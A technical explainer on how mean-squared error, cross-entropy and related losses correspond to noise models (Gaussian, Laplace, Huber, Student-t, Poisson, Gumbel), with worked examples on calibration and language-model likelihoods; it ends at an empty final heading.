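# What mean-squared error and cross-entropy assume about noise in the data

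## What does it mean to read a training loss as a likelihood?

A neural network is a function f with adjustable parameters. It takes an input x, such as a photograph or a row of measurements, and returns a prediction f(x) for a target y, such as the animal in the photograph or the price of a house. The loss L(y, f(x)) is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the examples small. When y is a number, the usual choice is mean-squared error, the average of (y − f(x))². When y is a category, the usual choice is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the recorded category.

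This description doesn't involve chance. Many engineers pick a loss because it is easy to minimise and gives useful predictions. *Deep learning*, a chapter of University of Cambridge lecture notes, describes cross-entropy on this view as coming "out of thin air". But minimising either loss gives the same network as maximising the probability of the training data under a particular assumption about how y scatters around the prediction. Statisticians call such an assumption a noise model. It matters because a network can predict well on average even when the noise model behind its loss is badly wrong about the scatter.

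### From probabilities to a sum of losses

Houses with the same floor area and number of rooms sell for different prices. The conditional distribution p(y | x) describes that spread by giving the probability of each y among cases that share the same x. (For a continuous y such as price, p is a density, meaning probability per unit of y.) A noise model uses the network's output f(x) to set this distribution, so p(y | x) becomes p(y | f(x)).

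The likelihood of a parameter setting is the probability, or density, that the model gives to the observed data. Suppose a coin lands heads three times and then tails. If θ is the probability of heads, the likelihood is θ³(1 − θ). It equals 0.063 at θ = 0.5, peaks at 0.105 when θ = 0.75, and falls to 0.073 at θ = 0.9. Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters at the peak.

For a data set of n examples the rule needs one more assumption, that the targets are independent of each other once the inputs are known. Then the probability of the whole set is a product:

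p(y₁ | f(x₁)) × p(y₂ | f(x₂)) × … × p(yₙ | f(xₙ))

Products like this are awkward. A thousand examples with probability 0.1 each give 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, gives this as a reason for working with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum without moving its peak. A minus sign then turns the maximum into a minimum, and the result is the negative log-likelihood:

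−log p(y₁ | f(x₁)) − log p(y₂ | f(x₂)) − … − log p(yₙ | f(xₙ))

Each term involves only one example, as in a training loss, because we assumed that the examples are independent. Two frames from the same video, or two readings from an instrument that drifts, violate that assumption.

### The recipe and where it breaks

The same step also runs backwards, from a loss to a distribution. MacKay, in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, a paper for the 1991 NIPS conference on neural networks, used a formula that amounts to

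p(y | f(x)) = exp(−L(y, f(x)) / T) / Z

Here T is a positive constant, and Z is the normaliser, the sum or integral of exp(−L/T) over every value y could take, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The negative logarithm of the right-hand side is L/T + log Z. If Z is the same whatever the network predicts, log Z is a constant, so minimising the loss is the same as maximising the likelihood. The two problems have different solutions if Z changes with the prediction.

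For squared error, Z is constant because the area under a Gaussian curve does not depend on where its centre lies (Bilbro and Van den Bout, 1992, *Maximum Entropy and Learning Theory*). The same argument applies to any loss that depends only on the difference y − f(x), as long as y can be any real number. Absolute error, for instance, matches the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian. Cross-entropy needs no normalising at T = 1, because exp(−L) is the probability that the network gave to the recorded class, and the class probabilities already sum to one.

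The hinge loss, which support vector machines use to separate two classes, fails the test. The loss is max(0, 1 − ys), where y is the label, either +1 or −1, and s is the model's score. The values for T = 1 are as follows.

| Score s | exp(−L) for y = +1 | exp(−L) for y = −1 | Z | Hinge loss for y = +1 | Negative log-likelihood for y = +1, after dividing by Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.736 | 1 | 0.693 |
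| 1 | 1 | 0.135 | 1.135 | 0 | 0.127 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.018 | 1.018 | 0 | 0.018 |

Dividing by Z produces proper probabilities but changes the loss. On a correct example, the hinge loss is the same for scores of 1 and 3, while the normalised loss is lower for 3. *Bayesian Methods for Support Vector Machines* (Sollich, 2002) addresses this problem, which Sollich had ignored in an earlier version of the theory, by normalising over whole data sets, inputs included. This keeps the hinge loss but requires the odd assumption that inputs are rarer where the score lies between −1 and 1.

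Squared error fails if y can only be 0 or 1, because Z then changes with the prediction. With T = 1, Z is 1.37 for a prediction of 0 and 1.56 for a prediction of 0.5. So whether the recipe works depends on both the loss and the values that y can take.

Alet, Gehring and colleagues (2024) write in *Functional Risk Minimization* that most common losses, including mean-squared error and cross-entropy, correspond to an assumed probability distribution for the data, but that this does not hold for losses in general. A loss that a user picks may have no connection with how the data arose. Berzal's claim that choosing a loss "is equivalent to assuming a specific probability distribution for your data" is therefore too strong. Even where the equivalence is exact, it is between two minimisation problems, so a person can minimise squared error without believing that the errors are Gaussian.

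Under squared error, the constant T has no effect on which f fits best, but it sets the width of the distribution, whose variance is T/2. If prices are in thousands of dollars, T = 2 means a typical scatter of $1,000 around the predictions, and T = 200 means a typical scatter of $10,000 around the same predictions. The width has to be estimated separately, a step that, according to the University of Cambridge's *Probabilistic deep learning*, has no counterpart when training is viewed only as loss minimisation. T does affect the fit if training includes a penalty on large weights, because it then sets the balance between the penalty and the data. Under cross-entropy, T cannot be chosen freely, because at any value other than 1 the powers of the class probabilities no longer sum to one and Z depends on the prediction.

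### From Gauss to neural networks

Least squares is older than its probabilistic justification. Legendre published it in 1805 as an approximation technique, without a probability model. In *Theoria Motus* (1809), Gauss assumed that observations have independent errors with a common density φ, and asked which φ would make the arithmetic mean the most probable value of the quantity measured. At the peak of the likelihood, the sum of φ′(u)/φ(u) over the errors u must be zero. The errors sum to zero at the mean, so for the peak always to fall there, φ′(u)/φ(u) must be proportional to u. The solution is the Gaussian density, φ(u) proportional to exp(−ku²/2), and maximizing the likelihood under this density is the same as minimizing the sum of squared errors.

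So Gauss assumed the normal law because it would justify averaging, which astronomers already did, rather than finding it by tabulating errors. Some historians have called the argument circular, but a kinder reading is that he was checking how well least squares agreed with accepted practice. The 1809 proof covers only the case where the observations take two distinct values. Gauss came to prefer a different defence, published in 1823, which doesn't assume the normal law. It shows that least squares has the smallest variance among estimates that are linear in the data and right on average.

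In the mid-1980s researchers trained neural networks by minimising squared error, even on yes-or-no targets. Baum and Wilczek (1988), in *Supervised Learning of Probability Distributions by Neural Networks*, proposed treating the outputs as probabilities, for example the probability that a patient has each of several diseases, and following the slope of the log-likelihood instead. They also objected that when the target is 0 and the output is a small number ε, the slope of the squared error is 2ε, so learning from that example nearly stops. The slope of the log-likelihood has size 1/(1 − ε), which stays close to one. Practitioners had worked around this problem by replacing targets of 1 and 0 with numbers such as 0.8 and 0.2.

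Denker and leCun pointed out in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions* (1990) that the outputs of a typical classifier of the time could not be taken directly as probabilities, since they need not be positive or sum to one. They suggested feeding the outputs into a second, statistical stage. Levin, Tishby and Solla took an approach from physics in *A Statistical Approach to Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1990). They required that minimising the error be equivalent to maximising a likelihood, and derived the exponential form above from that requirement. Bilbro and Van den Bout observed that their theory assumes Z does not depend on the network's weights. MacKay built on this work and listed the noise model as one of the three parts of a model, alongside the architecture and the penalty on the weights.

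### What counts as noise

Noise here means everything in y that x does not determine. Alet and colleagues give the example of houses sold in Boston in 2020. The data mix different neighbourhoods, months and colours, and if the input omits them, the price differences they cause become noise, even though these causes need not be random. Adding a column for the neighbourhood turns some of that noise into signal, a point that *JUCAL* (2026) makes about measuring extra features in general.

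A harder case is when x determines y, but in a way too complicated for the network to learn. The resulting error is not noise in the sense above, but it looks the same during training. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, split the expected squared error into two parts: the squared distance between the prediction and the true conditional mean, and the scatter of y around that mean. Training measures only the total, so a large loss alone doesn't show whether y is inherently unpredictable given x or the model is too weak.

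Uncertainty about the parameters is different from noise in the data. In the Cambridge notes' example, three heads in four tosses and three million heads in four million tosses both give an estimate of 0.75 for the probability of heads. The noise is the same in both cases, since the next toss is equally hard to predict. But the standard error of the estimate is about 0.22 after four tosses and about 0.0002 after four million. When a classifier reports 75% for "cat", that number is an estimated probability, like the 0.75 for heads, and doesn't indicate how many cats the network saw in training.

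The literature calls noise "aleatoric" uncertainty and ignorance about the true distribution "epistemic" uncertainty, and the usual way to tell them apart is to ask whether more data would reduce the uncertainty. This test is imperfect. If a thermometer has an unknown constant offset, a million readings from it won't reveal the offset, but one comparison with a reference thermometer will. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues from cases like this that some ignorance can be reduced only by data from a different source.

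### Judging a predicted distribution

Once a model's output stands for a distribution, there has to be a way to tell whether the distribution is any good. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a predicted distribution p is from the true distribution q:

KL(q, p) = the average, over outcomes y drawn from q, of log(q(y) / p(y))

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model's distribution from the true distribution q is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. For a coin that lands heads with probability 0.75, a forecast of 0.5 has a divergence of 0.13, in natural logarithms. The expected negative log-likelihood equals this divergence plus the entropy of q, which does not depend on the network. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood therefore picks the member of the model family with the smallest divergence from q.

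The negative log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define such a rule as a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true distribution. The rule is strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. The squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1, is strictly proper, and meteorologists call it the Brier score. The absolute difference is not proper. If rain has a 70% chance, a forecast of p has an expected absolute error of 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, which is smallest at p = 1, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by exaggerating. All strictly proper rules score the true distribution best in expectation, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that they can rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data.

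Calibration is a weaker requirement. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster gives. For a numerical target, the 90% intervals should contain the outcome 90% of the time. A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of 30% every morning is calibrated but does not distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

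The common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *V-ECE* (2026) traces to papers from 2015 and 2017. The calculation sorts predictions into bins by confidence, the probability that the classifier gives to its chosen class. It then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, which fall into two bins. The first bin has 60 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.90, and 48 are correct, an accuracy of 0.80. The second has 40 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.60, and 26 are correct, an accuracy of 0.65. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

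ECE can understate or overstate a model's miscalibration. It can understate it because errors inside a bin can cancel. For example, a model that states 0.82 where the truth is 0.88, and equally often states 0.88 where the truth is 0.82, shows no gap if both fall in one bin. ECE can overstate miscalibration because sampling error produces a gap in almost every bin, even when the model is perfectly calibrated. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) found, in simulations with models of known calibration, that this upward bias gets worse as the model's calibration gets better. A small difference in ECE between two good models on a small test set is therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated than the other.

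## What does mean-squared error assume about the data?

Mean-squared error is the part of a Gaussian negative log-likelihood that depends on the network. To see this, take one example with a single numerical target, and suppose that the target is the network's output plus a random error:

y = f(x) + e, where e is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ²

For a given x, the output f(x) is a fixed number, so y follows the same bell curve as e, shifted to f(x):

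p(y | f(x)) = (1 / √(2πσ²)) × exp(−(y − f(x))² / (2σ²))

Taking the negative logarithm gives

−log p(y | f(x)) = (y − f(x))² / (2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²)

For n independent examples these terms add up. Writing S for the sum of the squared errors, the total is

S / (2σ²) + (n/2) log(2πσ²)

The network's parameters affect only S, which is why σ drops out of the fit. Dividing S by n gives the mean-squared error.

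### The width of the noise

The best σ does depend on the network. With S held at its minimum, the slope of the total with respect to σ² is n/(2σ²) − S/(2σ⁴), which is zero at σ² = S/n. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the noise variance is therefore the mean-squared error on the training data. This means we can fit the function first and then compute the variance, as *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) describes. If a network predicts house prices in thousands of dollars with a mean-squared error of 400, the estimate of σ is $20,000. Mendez (2024), in *Fundamentals of Regression*, draws a 95% band at 1.96σ on either side of the prediction, which is about $39,000 here.

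This estimate of σ is too small if the network has fitted some of the noise. Mendez fitted polynomials to 60 noisy points with several outliers. A tenth-degree polynomial generally had a lower training error than a cubic, but its average squared error on held-out points was 0.46, compared with 0.33 for the cubic. If a network passes through every training point, S is zero and the likelihood grows without limit as σ shrinks. The University of Edinburgh's *Overview* of fitting probabilistic models mentions this danger for flexible regression models. Held-out errors give a safer estimate of σ.

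### Several outputs, and images

Now let each target be a vector with K components, and let the error vector be Gaussian with covariance σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. This means that every component has variance σ² and every pair of components has covariance zero. Gaussian components with zero covariance are independent, so the density is a product of K bell curves, and its negative logarithm is

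‖y − f(x)‖² / (2σ²) + (K/2) log(2πσ²)

Here ‖y − f(x)‖² is the sum of the squared errors over the K components. Again, σ does not affect which f fits best, and the estimate of σ² is the squared error averaged over all examples and components.

If the target is an image, the components are pixels. Halimi Razlighi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Task Semantic Communication for Joint Classification and Regression Tasks*, trained a network to estimate the depth at every pixel of street photographs. Their images have 256 × 512 pixels, so K is 131,072, and squared error corresponds to an independent Gaussian error in each pixel. A sample from this noise model looks like the predicted image covered in television static. A network's errors often make the whole image slightly too bright or shift it one pixel to the left, but the noise model almost never produces errors like these.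 Alet and colleagues also object that the actual noise in image prediction is usually much more structured.

In the depth network, σ affects the fit, much as it does when training includes a penalty on large weights. To turn the formula above into mean-squared error, Halimi Razlighi and colleagues set 2σ² = K. Taken literally, that makes σ equal to 256, which is far too wide for depth labels that they had normalised. The value of σ matters because they add the squared error to two cross-entropy losses, for labelling pixels as road, building and so on, and in such a sum 1/(2σ²) is the weight of the depth task relative to the others. It would make no difference if depth were the only task.

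### The assumptions one by one

Five assumptions went into the derivation, and each can fail on its own.

- The errors average zero at every x. If the scale behind the training data always reads 2 kg too high, the network learns weights that are 2 kg too high, and the training error gives no sign of it.
- The errors have a Gaussian shape. An error beyond 3σ should then occur about once in 370 cases, and one beyond 5σ about once in 1.7 million.
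- The variance is the same for every input, so the noise is homoscedastic. As *Fundamentals of Data-Driven Approaches to Acoustic Signal Detection, Filtering, and Transformation* (2025) points out, the network then has to fit large and small targets with the same precision. An error of $20,000 costs as much on a $100,000 flat as on a $5 million mansion.
- The outputs share one variance and their errors are uncorrelated. For a network that predicts height in metres and weight in kilograms, this makes an error of one metre as likely as an error of one kilogram. People usually rescale the outputs first for this reason.
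- The errors on different examples are independent.

Neither constant variance nor independence between examples implies the other, although Mendez derives independence from constant variance. If an instrument drifts, its errors can have the same variance all day and still not be independent.

None of the five assumptions is about how the inputs are distributed, or about the overall distribution of y. House prices across a city are strongly skewed, but their errors around the predictions could still be Gaussian. Squared error can also be useful when not all five assumptions hold, since it can find the conditional mean without Gaussian noise.

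Mean-squared error assumes equal variances and uncorrelated errors, but the loss can be adjusted if the actual variances or correlations are known. If the examples have different known variances, the likelihood divides each squared error by that example's variance, which gives weighted least squares. A reading with σ = 3 then counts one ninth as much as a reading with σ = 1. A network can also learn the variance, but this introduces other problems. If the errors in different outputs are correlated, the squared error becomes (y − f(x))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − f(x)), where Σ is their covariance matrix.

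Suppose the errors in two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The weighted loss is 1.05 if the prediction is too dark by 1 in both pixels, and 20 if it is too dark by 1 in one and too bright by 1 in the other. Plain squared error is 2 in both cases.

### Other noise models, other losses

A different shape for e gives a different loss. The Laplace density, the counterpart of absolute error, is exp(−|y − f(x)|/b) / (2b), and its negative logarithm is

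|y − f(x)| / b + log(2b)

Like σ, the width b does not affect which predictions fit best, and its maximum-likelihood estimate is the mean absolute error. For a group of cases with the same x, the best prediction is the median of their targets. Slightly raising the prediction reduces the error on each target above it and increases the error on each target below it by the same amount, so the total error is lowest when half the targets lie on each side.

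Student's t distribution has much heavier tails. With r = y − f(x), a width s, and a number ν, the "degrees of freedom", that controls the tails, its negative log-likelihood is

((ν + 1)/2) × log(1 + r²/(νs²)) + log s + a constant

For large ν this approaches the Gaussian case. For ν = 1 the distribution is the Cauchy, or Lorentzian, and the loss is log(1 + r²/s²) plus terms that don't depend on r. The statistics program described in GraphPad's *Curve Fitting Guide* uses this distribution for robust fitting. Its wide tails make outliers fairly common under the model, so outliers have little influence on the fitted curve. GraphPad's method for identifying outliers starts with such a fit, removes the points too far from it, and then fits the rest by ordinary least squares.

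Unlike σ and b, the width s affects the fit. It is inside the logarithm and determines how large an error must be before the error's influence starts to fall. The loss is also not convex, so training can stop at a poor solution near an outlier. Berzal derives a similar loss, log(1 + |r|), from a symmetric distribution with power-law tails, and that loss isn't convex either.

Counts need a model of another kind, because the noise isn't something added to the output with a fixed width. If f(x) is the expected number of events, the Poisson probability of seeing y of them is f(x)^y × exp(−f(x)) / y!, and the loss is

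f(x) − y log f(x)

after dropping log y!, which does not involve the network. Monroy, Bacca and Tachella (2024), in *Generalized Recorrupted-to-Recorrupted*, use this loss for images from photon-counting devices. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. A pixel that should receive 4 photons has a standard deviation of 2, and one that should receive 10,000 has a standard deviation of 100.

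The slope of the Poisson loss with respect to the output is (f(x) − y)/f(x), the error divided by the predicted variance. A count ten photons above the prediction therefore has a tenth of the effect when the prediction is 100 that it has when the prediction is 10. The Poisson distribution has no separate width to estimate, so the targets have to be raw counts. If they were rescaled, as people routinely do with squared error, their variance would no longer equal their mean.

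For positive quantities such as prices, the scatter often grows in proportion to the size. Berzal describes the common treatment of training on log y with squared error. This assumes Gaussian noise on the logarithm, so a prediction that is 10% too high gets the same penalty for a flat as for a mansion. Exponentiating the network's output gives the median price. The mean is higher by a factor of exp(σ²/2), about 13% higher for σ = 0.5, so predicting it also requires σ.

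### Huber's compromise

Huber (1992), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, a paper that first appeared in 1964, studied data that are mostly Gaussian but contaminated by a small share of errors from some other distribution. The estimators that hold up best in the worst case lie between the sample mean and the sample median. They minimise a loss that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones:

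ρ(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ c, and c|r| − c²/2 if |r| > c

The Huber loss corresponds, through exp(−loss), to a density that is Gaussian in the middle and has the exponential tails of the Laplace distribution. Huber derived this density as the least favourable one, meaning the contaminated distribution under which the centre is hardest to estimate.

The threshold c balances efficiency under Gaussian noise against protection from contaminated data. *Block-wise Minimization-Majorization algorithm for Huber's criterion* (Ollila and Mian, 2020) gives the usual choice as c = 1.345, with errors measured in units of σ. If the noise is Gaussian, this choice is 95% as efficient as least squares, so it needs about 5% more data to reach the same accuracy. By Huber's theory, it gives the best protection when roughly 6% of the data are contaminated.

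That guidance helps only if σ is known. Meyer (2019), in *An Alternative Probabilistic Interpretation of the Huber Loss*, finds the density hard to reason about and suggests another interpretation, in which the recorded target and the prediction each differ from the true value by Laplace noise. Minimising Huber's loss then minimises an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, and c corresponds to the width of the noise in the recorded targets. Meyer tested this by fitting polynomials to 10,000 points with Laplace, logistic or Cauchy noise. For all three, the best c rose almost linearly with the width of the noise.

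Meyer also applied this reading to Faster R-CNN, a program that draws boxes around objects in photographs by adjusting a set of reference boxes. The loss in the original paper implied that human annotators misplace the centre of an object by about the full width of a reference box. The released code used different constants, which implied errors of a ninth or a tenth of the width. This noise model is far more plausible, and according to Meyer the developers adopted it without knowing it.

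For several outputs, *Probabilistic Regression with Huber Distributions* (2021) applies the Huber loss to the length of the whole error vector, whereas an earlier version applies it to each component separately. If a position is off by 3 metres east and 4 metres north, and c = 1, the loss is 4.5 on the length and 6 summed over the components. Squared error is 25 either way, because the squared length is the sum of the squared components.

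### Five readings and an outlier

Suppose an instrument measures the same quantity five times and returns 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 6.0. The model is a single number m. Under squared error the best m is the mean, 2.0, which is not close to any of the readings. The squared errors are 1, 0.81, 1.21, 1 and 16, which average 4.0, so the estimate of σ is 2.0. Under absolute error the best m is the median, 1.0.

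The difference comes from the slope of each loss, which measures how strongly a reading pulls on m. The table uses a value of 1 for every width and for Huber's c. With m at 1.0, the reading of 1.1 has an error of 0.1 and the reading of 6.0 has an error of 5. The column for an error of 50 corresponds to changing the last reading to 51.

| Noise model | Loss for error r | Pull at r = 0.1 | Pull at r = 5 | Pull at r = 50 | Best m for the five readings |
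|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | r²/2 | 0.1 | 5 | 50 | 2.0 |
| Laplace | \|r\| | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Huber | r²/2, then \|r\| − ½ | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Student-t, ν = 1 | log(1 + r²) | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 1.05 |

Under squared error, the outlier pulls 50 times as hard as the reading of 1.1, and the other four readings balance it only when m reaches 2.0. Under absolute error, each reading pulls equally hard, however far away it lies. Huber's loss caps the pull at c, and lowering c to 0.1 brings the fit down to 1.03. Under the Student-t loss, the pull eventually shrinks as the error grows, so a reading of 51 would disturb the fit less than a reading of 6 does.

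The outlier widens the fitted Gaussian as well as shifting its centre. The first four readings have a standard deviation of 0.07, which puts 6.0 about 70 standard deviations from their mean. In the Gaussian fitted to all five readings, 6.0 is only two standard deviations from the mean, so a check for errors beyond 3σ would miss it. That Gaussian puts only 3.5% of its probability between 0.9 and 1.1, where four of the five readings lie.

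Switching to absolute error corrects the estimated centre but barely improves the estimated width. The estimate of b is 1.04, almost entirely because of the outlier, and the fitted Laplace distribution puts only 9% of its probability between 0.9 and 1.1. Ollila and Mian note that the maximum-likelihood width under Huber's density isn't robust either. The Student-t model with ν = 1 does much better once s is also estimated by maximum likelihood. The estimate of s is about 0.06, which puts 67% of the probability between 0.9 and 1.1 and still leaves 0.7% for errors larger than 5.

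Whether 1.0 is a better answer than 2.0 depends on how the 6.0 arose. If someone misread the dial, 1.0 is clearly better. But if the numbers are the hours a machine stood idle on five successive days, the 6.0 comes from a real breakdown, and the total is 10 hours. Multiplying the mean of 2.0 by five gives that total, whereas using the median of 1.0 gives only 5 hours.

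## What does cross-entropy assume about the labels?

Cross-entropy assumes that each recorded label is a random draw from the class probabilities the network outputs. A class label can't be modeled as the network's output plus an error, because there is no number halfway between "cat" and "dog".

With two classes, let y be 1 for "cat" and 0 for anything else, and let p = f(x) be the network's probability of "cat". Statisticians call a draw with two outcomes a Bernoulli draw. One formula covers both outcomes, because an exponent of zero turns the unwanted factor into 1:

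p(y | f(x)) = p^y × (1 − p)^(1 − y)

The negative logarithm is

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

and its average over the examples is binary cross-entropy.

With K classes, the network outputs K probabilities, and cross-entropy assumes the label is a categorical draw that picks class k with probability pₖ. The loss is minus the log of the recorded class's probability. Textbooks often write the label as a one-hot vector y, with a 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. The loss is then minus the sum of yₖ log pₖ over the classes, where only the recorded class's term can be nonzero.

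The last layer of a network produces unrestricted numbers, called logits, while probabilities have to be positive and sum to one. The University of Cambridge notes point out that maximising a likelihood under such constraints is awkward. The softmax function avoids the problem by converting any logits s₁, s₂, … into valid probabilities:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all classes j

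Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding 5 to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit sₖ is pₖ − yₖ, the predicted probability minus the target. Berzal shows that squared error has a slope of the same form when the network's output goes into the loss unchanged.

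### A photograph that seven people in ten call a cat

Suppose ten people look at a blurred photograph and seven of them call it a cat. If all ten labels go into training, the average loss on this photograph is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

The slope of the loss is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.7. The loss there is 0.611 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It rises to 0.693 at p = 0.5 and to 1.389 at p = 0.99, where each of the three minority labels has a loss of 4.6. No network can get a loss below 0.611 on these ten labels, because 0.611 is their entropy.

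Most data sets store only one label per photograph. If that label is "cat", the loss on this photograph keeps falling as p, the predicted probability of "cat", approaches 1. The network will settle near 0.7 only if it gives similar photographs similar predictions and about 70% of them are labeled "cat". A network large enough to fit every label separately can instead predict a probability near 1 for each photograph's label, which is one way networks become overconfident.

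The label of a cat picture can be random even if the animal isn't. The randomness may come from who labelled the picture, or from something the picture doesn't show. The Cambridge notes acknowledge that calling the label random sounds odd, since most people would say it's simply a cat.

### What is left to assume

Real errors may not follow a Gaussian distribution, but any set of frequencies over K classes is a categorical distribution, so assuming one can't misstate the shape of the label noise. A categorical distribution also has no separate width parameter like σ. A Bernoulli label, for example, has variance p(1 − p), so a network that predicts the right probability also gives the right variance.

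Cross-entropy assumes that each example has one label, drawn independently of the other labels from probabilities determined by the input x.

A photograph of both a cat and a dog breaks the rule of one label per example. The usual fix is to model each class as a separate Bernoulli draw. This assumes that, given the photograph, knowing whether a cat is present gives no further information about whether a dog is present.

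Independence is harder to check, because labels can violate it even when each label has the right distribution on its own. Suppose 100 blurred photographs each have a 70% chance of the label "cat". If the draws are independent, the number of "cat" labels will be around 70, with a standard deviation of 4.6. Now suppose that seven people in ten call every such photograph a cat, the other three never do, and one person picked at random labels all 100. Each label still has a 70% chance of being "cat", so the marginal distributions are unchanged, but the joint distribution is very different because the count is either 100 or 0. Cross-entropy would treat the 100 labels as 100 separate pieces of evidence about the photographs, although they all reflect one person's habit.

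### The same loss from Gumbel noise

Softmax cross-entropy can also be derived from a model in which noise enters before the label is chosen. Each class gets a score equal to its logit plus a random number, and the label is the class with the highest score. *A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise* (Collier, Mustafa and colleagues, 2020) takes this model from econometrics, where the score is the utility of an option to someone choosing among several. If the random numbers are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, the probability that class k has the highest score is exactly its softmax probability.

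The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell with a longer tail on the right, a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 1.28. A draw falls below g with probability exp(−exp(−g)). Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity*, prove the result by adding up all the ways in which class k can win. Suppose its noisy score is m. The density of that score is

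exp(sₖ − m) × exp(−exp(sₖ − m))

and each other class j stays below m with probability exp(−exp(sⱼ − m)). Multiplying all of these together gives

exp(sₖ − m) × exp(−Z exp(−m))

with the same Z as in the softmax. Integrating over every possible m gives exp(sₖ)/Z, which is the softmax probability.

Huijben and colleagues also describe a more intuitive version. Students arrive at a scientific poster at random at a rate of 8 per hour and professors at 2 per hour, so the first visitor is a student with probability 8/10. The negative logarithm of each group's waiting time equals the logarithm of its rate plus Gumbel noise. The logits are therefore log 8 and log 2, and the group that arrives first has the highest noisy score.

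Gaussian noise on the logits would also define a classifier, but *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that the class probabilities then have no closed form, because computing them means integrating over the largest of several Gaussian variables. The width of the Gumbel noise can't be estimated separately, since doubling it has the same effect on the label as halving every logit. Alet and colleagues observe that noise on the logits is also noise on the biases of the last layer, the constants that it adds to its outputs. Ordinary cross-entropy can therefore be read as treating those biases as random.

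In a later paper, *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification* (2021), Collier, Mustafa and colleagues call independent, identical Gumbel noise too restrictive. They argue that for a photograph of a dog, there may be a lot of noise about the breed and almost none about whether it shows an elephant, and that the noise on similar breeds may be correlated. But the softmax can represent the label probabilities for such a photograph, with nearly equal logits for the plausible breeds and a very low one for "elephant". Any noise on the scores produces a list of class probabilities for a single label, and setting each logit to log pₖ, the log of that class's probability, reproduces the list.

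So if Gumbel noise is restrictive here, the network must be the reason. One of the networks that Collier and colleagues train computes logits for 21,843 classes as a linear function of only 2,048 features, so it can't set every logit freely. It may therefore fit the labels better with a different noise distribution, even though the softmax itself doesn't restrict the class probabilities.

The Gumbel model implies Luce's choice axiom, under which the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on which other options are available. Suppose annotators split 60% "cat", 30% "fox" and 10% "dog", and someone adds "lynx" to the list. The axiom requires the three old shares to shrink by the same factor, but "lynx" would probably take a larger fraction of the "cat" labels than of the "dog" labels. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*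 (1977) proves that, among models that add independent noise of one common shape to each option, only Gumbel noise satisfies the axiom for choices among three options. For choices between two, other distributions also satisfy it. A classifier with a fixed list of classes never tests the axiom, but the axiom can matter for preference data, where people compare changing sets of answers.

### Text, one token at a time

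A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts each token from the ones before it, and its loss is the sum of the cross-entropies. This might seem to treat the tokens as independent draws, but it doesn't. By the chain rule of probability, any distribution over a sequence of n tokens satisfies

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

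This is an identity, true of every joint distribution. The sum of the cross-entropies is therefore the negative log-likelihood of the whole document.

Suppose half the documents in a collection are "New York" and the other half are "Los Angeles". A model that follows the chain rule has a loss of log 2, or 0.69, on the first word and zero on the second, because the first word determines the second. A model that drew the two words independently would have a total loss of 1.39 and give a quarter of its probability to "New Angeles". Squared error on an image similarly assumes that the errors in different pixels are independent. Some image generators, such as PixelCNN, instead predict each pixel from the earlier ones, so the difference comes from the factorisation rather than the type of data.

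In practice, a language model can use only a limited number of preceding tokens to predict the next one. A limit of 8,000 tokens amounts to assuming that anything earlier provides no further information about the next token once those 8,000 are known.

Adding up the losses of different documents during training assumes that the documents are independent. Alet and colleagues point out that text from the internet mixes many writers and sources that the input doesn't describe. A model that reads the preceding text can represent this mixture with a categorical distribution. After an opening "The", the correct prediction is a mixture of what many kinds of writer would put next. After a page of blank verse, little doubt remains about the kind of writer, so the mixture narrows. Alet and colleagues' claim that one function can't capture both Shakespeare and a Wikipedia writer, and that the mismatch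 shows up as noise, is therefore too strong for such a model.

Documents by the same author are dependent when the author isn't recorded. A thousand posts by one blogger share that person's vocabulary, opinions and mistakes, but the loss counts them as a thousand separate samples of how people write. It also counts copies of the same news story on fifty websites as fifty samples.

### Squared error on class labels

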